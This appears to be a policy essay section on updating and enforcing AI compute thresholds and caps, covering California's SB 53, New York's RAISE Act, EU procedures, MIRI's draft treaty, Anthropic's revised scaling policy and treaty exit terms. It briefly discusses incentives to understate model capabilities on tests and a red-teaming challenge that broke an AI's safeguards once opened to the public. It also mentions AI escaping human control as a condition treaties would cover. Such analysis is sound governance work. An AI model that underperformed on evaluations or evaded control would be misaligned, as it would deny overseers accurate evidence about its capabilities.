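California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a weaker update clause. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and new laws normally take effect the following January, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would probably change nothing before 2028.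 By then the largest training runs may be more than four times as big.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed in 2025, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but later amendments replaced this with a $500 million revenue test, as in California. The amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and report every year, but the threshold is set in the statute.

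Neither revenue threshold rises with inflation. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so the laws will gradually cover somewhat smaller companies. This hardly matters for AI developers, because their revenue changes much faster than prices. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, from $386 million in 2024. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, its test would have used 2024 revenue, and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, would have been exempt from the law's heaviest duties with or without an inflation clause.

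Inflation adjustment can make a threshold drift faster. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The dollar threshold would have risen each year with consumer prices. If a training run costs $100 million at first and compute gets cheaper by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same run costs $27 million after five years, while the threshold has risen to $116 million. The bill would also have let a state agency reset the number of operations from 2027, but a model below the dollar threshold still wouldn't have been covered.

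### Three procedures for the EU

*Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben and colleagues wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares three ways to keep the EU's threshold up to date.

A dynamic threshold is set by a formula tied to the size of the leading models, for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. No one has to decide on each update, but developers can't plan around the threshold because a competitor's announcement may change their duties. It also doesn't adjust when better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, and leading laboratories could influence it through what they choose to disclose.

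Another procedure is to review the number at fixed intervals, perhaps once or twice a year, using evidence from industry and independent experts. This gives regulators time to consider the risks found in earlier assessments and their own workload. But developers know the dates, so they can time their projects and disclosures to suit the review. A breakthrough just after one review also isn't considered until the next.

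The remaining option is ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body that can change the threshold whenever the evidence justifies it. This option is the fastest to respond but also the most expensive, because the body needs skilled staff at all times and strict rules to keep it accountable. Developers might also face an assessment they hadn't expected.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment. They think a permanent staff would notice trends that occasional committees miss, understand the technology better, and be able to work with regulators abroad. They also suggest combining the procedures, with an emergency route for breakthroughs and a minimum time between ordinary changes.

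Their preference makes sense for a threshold that triggers tests, where a mistake wastes some time and money. It is harder to justify for a cap, because a committee that can ban a project at any moment will face heavy pressure from the companies and governments concerned. In the EU, continuous monitoring wouldn't by itself produce quick changes. The Commission would still have to adopt a delegated act and wait three to six months for possible objections, unless Parliament and the Council both said earlier that they had none.

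### Immediate changes with a veto

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has the fastest procedure. It would create a technical body led by a Director-General, overseen by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The technical body would propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto them. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could change a limit immediately. That change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either country could block its approval.

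The technical body would have better evidence than any of the regulators above. Developers would have to show it their code and training data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, and the body could ask for copies of the model during training. It would see new methods in use without waiting for published papers or benchmark results. Scher and colleagues expect these medium-sized runs to show how fast algorithms are improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

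The veto is a practical concession, since neither country is likely to accept a treaty that lets others set its limits. But it makes the thirty-day rule much weaker than it looks. Suppose the Director-General cuts the cap to a third of its level after a breakthrough. A government whose companies want the old cap back can restore it by withholding agreement for thirty days, without having to argue for it or vote against the cut.

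The table compares the procedures, including what happens if nobody responds to a change once someone has set it in motion.

| Procedure | Who makes the change | Delay | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU stability reserve | Commission, by formula | About 3 months | Nobody, without a new law | It takes effect |
| Montreal Convention | ICAO, by formula | 6 months | A majority of members | It takes effect |
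| Maritime protocol | IMO committee, by vote | 3 years | A quarter of members | It takes effect |
| EU AI Act | Commission | 3 to 6 months | Parliament or Council | It takes effect |
| Montreal Protocol | Members, by consensus or, as a last resort, by vote | 6 months from notice | Over a third of the votes, or half of either group | No decision, no change |
| MIRI's emergency power | Director-General | None | United States or China | It lapses after 30 days |
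| California's SB 53 | Legislature, after advice | Usually until next January | Legislature or governor | The old number stays |

If a cap is meant to fall, the lower number should apply by default. MIRI's treaty could move toward this while keeping the veto if an emergency cut stayed in force until a Council member formally vetoed it. Either country could still end the cut, but it would have to do so openly and take the blame.

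### A formula with a speed limit

A formula can handle ordinary years and leave only the unusual ones to people. Suppose the formula divides a cap of 10^26 FLOP each year by the measured factor of algorithmic progress, but never by more than 4. The measured factors in the first three years are 3, 6 and 16.

| Year | Measured progress | Cap divided by | Resulting cap | Cap needed for constant protection | Gap |
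|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.5-fold |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 6-fold |

The cap has fallen by a factor of 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, but keeping protection constant required a factor of 3 × 6 × 16 = 288. The cap is therefore 6 times too high to keep protection constant, and an emergency review has to decide how to respond.

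The speed limit is useful because the 16 may be wrong. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than that, and a few unusual models can change them a lot. If true progress in the third year was only 3, the right total reduction was 54. The bounded rule came close with 48, but an unbounded rule would have cut the cap to less than a fifth of the right level and banned a good deal of harmless work. If the 16 was right, the bounded cap is six times too high, and a developer can train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. The reviewers have to find out quickly whether the 16 is right.

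The agreement can start the review automatically when the gap passes a set size, say a factor of 2. It should also specify which limit applies during the review. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it is safer to apply the full cut at once and let the review reverse it. This delays a developer with a legitimate project by a few months, but keeping the old limit until the review ends gives every developer a few months to train a model at six times the intended limit, and nobody can undo that.

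Without a review, the wording of the formula determines whether the gap ever closes. If the formula counts only each year's progress, the cap stays six times too high forever. If it counts all progress since the start, much as ICAO counts inflation since the last revision, the cap can catch up when progress slows. For example, if progress slows to a factor of 2 a year while the cap keeps falling fourfold, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, then to 1.5, and closes in the third year.

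Measuring total progress from the start also corrects earlier measurement errors. Suppose progress is threefold every year, but the first year's is mistakenly measured as sixfold. A formula based on yearly changes would leave the cap permanently at half its correct level. A formula based on total progress would set the cap at a sixth of its original level in the first year, then at the correct level of a ninth in the second.

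### Rules that only tighten

Some drafters may want a one-way rule, under which a cap can fall but never rise, because developers would then gain nothing by lobbying for an increase. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have used its fast-track procedure for adjusting limits mostly to tighten them. The protocol also lets any country set stricter limits for itself.

If the cap can be lowered but never raised, a cut that goes too far can become permanent. This is a small problem for a formula based on total progress as long as algorithms keep improving quickly. Suppose an exaggerated estimate of progress cuts the cap to a twelfth of its original level when it should be a ninth. If progress is threefold a year, a twelfth becomes the right level after about three months. But the cap stays too low indefinitely if progress stops, or if people find a reliable way to make more capable models safe.

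An absolute one-way rule therefore suits an agreement of a few years better than one of several decades. For a longer agreement, it seems wiser to make increases difficult without forbidding them, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote and a year's notice. The treaty can also permit exceptions without changing the cap. After the Montreal Protocol's limit for CFCs reached zero, members could still allow uses they agreed were essential. MIRI's technical body could similarly authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to the veto.

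### What developers reveal, and when

Whoever sets the number depends on information from the companies being regulated. Under a dynamic threshold, a company gains from exaggerating its largest run. If the cap instead falls as algorithms improve, companies gain from hiding better algorithms, because every published improvement lowers the cap for all of them. This secrecy would make the field harder for outsiders to follow, since open publication is one of the main ways they do so.

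Erben and colleagues warn that under ongoing assessment, a developer could time the disclosure of a capability to shift the threshold and disadvantage competitors, without ever releasing the model. For example, a company that has quietly become four times as efficient as its rivals might publish its method just before a review. The cap would then fall to a quarter of its previous level. The company could still train what it wants, but its rivals would have to stop until they had learned the method.

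Regulators can reduce both problems by collecting the data confidentially from every developer at once, on a fixed timetable, and having auditors check it. Then no company chooses when to report, and none lowers its own cap by publishing a paper, because the regulator already has the information. Regulators could also wait until several developers use a method before counting it in full, but until then the first developer to use it could exploit it under a cap that is too high.

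Fixed dates also let developers avoid a reduction by starting runs early. If a cap falls fourfold every 1 January, a developer will hurry to start its largest run in December. Spreading the same fall over twelve months lowers the cap by only about 11% a month, so developers gain little by rushing. Measuring algorithmic progress every month would be impractical, but a formula can spread each yearly result over the following year.

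### Planning under a moving limit

Training a large model usually takes two to six months, and planning starts earlier. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that developers know roughly what to expect. The formula above goes further by setting a lower limit on future caps. If the cap is now C, then outside an emergency it will be at least C/4 in a year and C/16 in two. A company can safely plan a run of C/4 for next year, and it knows that a larger run might exceed the cap.

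The cap can also fall during a long training run. If it falls fourfold a year, it halves during a six-month run. The obvious solution is to apply the limit in force on the day the developer commits its chips to the run. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify regulators at the same point when a run will exceed the EU's threshold. This is between a few days and two weeks before training starts, when the developer has settled its plans but hasn't yet spent most of the money. The agreement would also need to set a maximum length for such runs, or a developer could start one under today's cap and keep it going for years.

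Some emergencies can't wait for the run to finish. MIRI's draft handles these separately from the cap by letting the technical body pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. This power makes it easier to keep the cap predictable, because regulators can stop one dangerous project without changing everyone's limit. Developers will accept it more readily if the body has to give its reasons and set a deadline for deciding whether the run may continue.

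## What happens when a commitment becomes too costly to keep

A compute cap can follow its index exactly and still fail, because indexation preserves the cap's effect but doesn't limit the burden on developers. Suppose a treaty body divides MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP by three every year to match algorithmic progress. Suppose also that a developer can just afford a run at the limit in the first year, that its budget never changes, and that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year. The table compares this cap with one that stays at 10^24 FLOP. The burden is the compute the developer could afford divided by the compute it may use.

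| Years | Fixed cap, in first-year FLOP | Burden of fixed cap | Indexed cap, in first-year FLOP | Burden of indexed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 1 | 10^24 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 | 10^24 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 | 10^24 | about 900 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10^28 | 14 | 10^24 | about 810,000 |

The last column somewhat overstates the loss. Capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the developer gives up a similar step in capability each year. Nobody knows how much money each step would be worth.

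A government will probably stay in a treaty as long as the protection it gets and the penalty for leaving together outweigh the burden. Suppose the protection is worth 100 a year, the penalty is 50, and the burden starts at 10 and grows by 40% a year. The burden passes 150 after about eight years. Doubling the penalty to 100 raises the threshold to 200, which the burden passes less than a year later. If the burden instead grew by 10 a year, it would reach 150 after 14 years and 200 after 19. Raising the penalty therefore delays withdrawal much less when the burden compounds.

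### When one graphics card is enough

Enforcement can fail even if every government wants to stay. Assume that one consumer graphics card can sustain 10^14 FLOP per second, about a tenth of what MIRI assumes for an H100. In 30 days it performs

10^14 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP

The cap starts at about 3,900 times the card's level. If it falls by a factor of *a* each year, it reaches that level after ln(3,900)/ln(*a*) years.

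| Yearly factor a | Years until one card can reach the cap in 30 days | The same, if cards also get 1.3 times faster each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

At that point, enforcing the cap would mean watching what people do on their home computers.

These dates assume steady progress all the way down to small training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements were worth less at very small scales. A consumer card may also have too little memory to train a useful model efficiently. Both would push the dates back. Somebody with ten cards, however, would reach the same point about two years sooner at a factor of 3.

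A falling cap comes within reach of larger groups of chips much earlier. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need about 730 days to reach the starting cap, while the single card would need more than 300 years. If the cap falls threefold a year, it will be low enough after 2.9 years for those 16 chips to reach in 30 days. If it falls 60-fold a year, that takes about nine months.

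Starting with a higher cap doesn't help for long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulatory proposals often cite figures such as 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling. Compared with a cap of 10^24, that postpones the single-card date by 2.1 years at a factor of 3 a year, but by only seven months at a factor of 60. The paper proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute than the previous record. This may well set the limit at the right level, but inspectors would still have to find the computers it applies to.

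Better inspection methods will take time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties and expect most of the methods they review to need years of development. For example, Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring built into chips is two to five years away. If the cap is already in force and algorithms improve threefold a year, a single card will be enough after about seven and a half years, and a five-year wait would use up two-thirds of that time.

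### What governments could lose

Governments that don't want to restrain AI now might want to later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes four ways they could lose that option. Chips could spread too widely to track, compute limits could stop working, someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint could become politically impossible.

Inspection gets much harder once a dangerous model exists, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who could previously concentrate on large data centres would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve this, because training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Even the largest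 open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Barnett also rates how hard each loss would be to reverse. He thinks governments could overcome the influence of AI companies or a rival's refusal to accept inspections, but that recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible. A treaty body can lower a cap that is too high, but researchers would still know any methods that had been published.

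Commitments may also become politically harder to keep. As economies and armies come to depend on AI, and investors fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, stopping would cause greater visible losses.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. His evidence is an analysis of possible pathways, and the same uncertainty means a government can't tell whether it is acting ten years too soon. His argument is therefore strongest for cheap measures. He proposes several fairly cheap ones that would preserve the option of a cap without imposing one, such as recording where chips are, building location checks into new chips, and encouraging small users to rent computing instead of buying chips.

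### Restricting research to protect the cap

MIRI would use restrictions to slow algorithmic progress. If they cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a single card would reach the falling cap in about 20 years instead of 7.5, so even restrictions that only partly worked could help. But one discovery as valuable as the Transformer, which by one estimate saved a factor of 7.2, would shorten those 20 years by about five.

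The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- methods for training across scattered computers
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Without the chip rules, better hardware would undo part of the gain. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year and cards 1.3-fold, the 20 years would shrink to about 12.

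An international office would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. An unfamiliar method in the code for a medium-sized training run would also suggest secret research.

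Whether tracking researchers is practical depends on how many people it has to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Tracking them seems feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on an alternative kind of AI without anyone noticing. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that governments may refuse to open classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, tracking people will achieve far less.

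The restrictions would also be hard to define. A method that makes a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose model, so officials would have to make many borderline decisions about what scientists may publish. American law offers a precedent, since it treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have done so, but the government dropped it.

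Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They list other drawbacks of their treaty, including the loss of useful AI, the end of the American lead, and losses for industry and financial markets. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. They reply that racing to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because one to ten people might end up controlling the technology. This argument should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a danger they consider remote.

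Governments could reduce the burden on researchers by paying them to do something else. In 1994 several countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. A similar scheme for 5,000 AI researchers, at $1 million each, would cost $5 billion a year. The scheme would make restrictions on the large companies easier to sustain, though it wouldn't solve the problem of small teams elsewhere.

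### When rivals carry on

A voluntary promise can become too hard to keep much sooner than a treaty, because it takes only one rival that carries on developing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe. It dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, from February 2026. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company will still hold itself to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

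Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its promise would lead to legislation or a treaty, but neither had happened. He argued that a company that stopped while others continued would lose its credibility on AI risks and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old commitments pressured staff to understate what models could do, without adding much safety.

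Karnofsky's point applies to any capability limit that gives a company a motive to score low on tests. A promise that is too burdensome to keep can therefore damage the evidence it relies on before anyone openly breaks it.

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts part of Anthropic's reasoning, that releasing a dangerous model might not make matters worse if a rival is going to release an equally dangerous one anyway. But he objects to the policy's claim that Anthropic "cannot" make certain commitments alone, and says "will not" would be more accurate. He concludes that voluntary commitments don't work.

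The company's logic holds better for some dangers than for others. A criminal who can already use one model to build a weapon may gain little from a second. But with accidents and thefts, each developer adds its own risk. If every dangerous model had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, three of them would bring the risk to about 14%. If one company stopped, the danger would still fall, even if the others carried on.

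### Promises that bind only if others match them

A conditional commitment takes effect only when rivals accept the same limit. Suppose a company that pauses alone loses 10 and gains safety benefits worth 2, but loses only 3 and gains benefits worth 8 if its rivals pause too. If it promises to pause regardless and nobody follows, it ends up 8 worse off. With a conditional promise, it ends up 5 better off if the others join and loses nothing if they don't. It can therefore promise much more than it could alone, and it has less reason to look for a way out later.

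A promise to stop only if every other developer joins may never take effect. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 33%. Requiring at least four to join raises the chance to 74%, but if only four join, the fifth might pull ahead. The developers also need a way to verify that the others have stopped, or each can claim that the condition hasn't been met.

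Anthropic's remaining promise binds only while the company has a substantial lead. Suppose a company is seven months ahead and considers four months the smallest substantial lead. It can pause for three months before the promise stops binding. If it is only three months ahead, it doesn't have to pause at all. The promise therefore gives no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The pressure that Karnofsky described also shifts to the estimate of the lead, because the company now has a reason to understate it. An outside body could judge the lead instead, if it had access to several companies' unreleased models.

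Governments face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they could enforce it worldwide.

### Planning the end

The parties can reduce the pressure to break a commitment by agreeing in advance how it will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight cases, mostly arms-control and environmental treaties. None specified a goal that would end the agreement once it was met. Their terms for ending mainly covered what happens if a country wants to leave early.

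Treaties that allow members to withdraw have a mixed record. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, was to last at least about 14 years, and any member could end it after that with two years' notice. Japan gave notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it prevented the country from defending itself against new threats. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members don't recognise the withdrawal.

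Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country normally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances may also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions.

Finke grades possible conditions for ending a commitment on four qualities, including accuracy, verifiability and sovereignty. An accurate condition shows whether the danger has fallen, and a verifiable one lets everyone see whether it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom countries keep. The grades are his own judgements, and he considers accuracy the most important quality.

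| Way of ending or relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No ending in the text | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

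An expiry date is clear, but it does not depend on whether more compute would be safe. It can also let years of accumulated progress take effect at once. In the first example of this section, the developer could afford about 900 times the permitted compute after five years, and could use all of it the day the cap expired. Finke expects limits to rise gradually instead. If the cap could rise at most fourfold every six months, the same increase would take five steps over at least two years.

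Safety conditions come closer to what the parties want, but they are hard to write. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a field of safety research with years of proven success, and agreement among experts that its methods work, but neither requirement has an obvious test. Even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Parties that had relaxed a treaty's limit because of the first result would have done so too early.

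Finke therefore recommends deciding later what developers must achieve before the limit can rise. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

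This gives researchers time to learn what makes a good condition. But if the agreement lapses without a deal, a country that wants the cap gone only has to reject every proposal for five years. MIRI's draft instead lasts indefinitely, so a country that thinks the danger has passed must persuade the others or withdraw. For a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe, it seems safer to keep the old limit for a fixed period during a dispute and give any country that finds this intolerable the right to withdraw.

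### How long a departing country should wait

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Members could then respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

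Scher and colleagues would make withdrawal from the treaty take twelve months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other countries could act against it, with military force as a last resort. These terms make leaving less dangerous for everyone else, but a major power may refuse to join a treaty that is so hard to leave.

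A four-month notice period would work less well if the country leaving were the United States or China, which already have the data centres. Either could start a forbidden training run on the day its notice ended. The other could start its own only a few days later if it gave notice as soon as it heard the news. But then the agreement would end for both, and they would have had only four months to save it.

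A temporary exception could preserve the treaty in the case that worries Finke. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and an outsider trains a model with 3 × 10^24. The treaty could let members match that amount, under inspection, until the outsider stopped. They would give up some protection but keep the monitoring and their promises to each other.

A company could use a similar rule for a spending pledge it can no longer afford. A company with annual revenue of $2 billion and a pledge of 5% would owe $100 million a year. It might pay 2%, or $40 million a year, for two bad years and then repay the missing $120 million over the next four. Britain's cuts to foreign aid had no repayment schedule. The company would still need an independent fund in case it went bankrupt before repaying.
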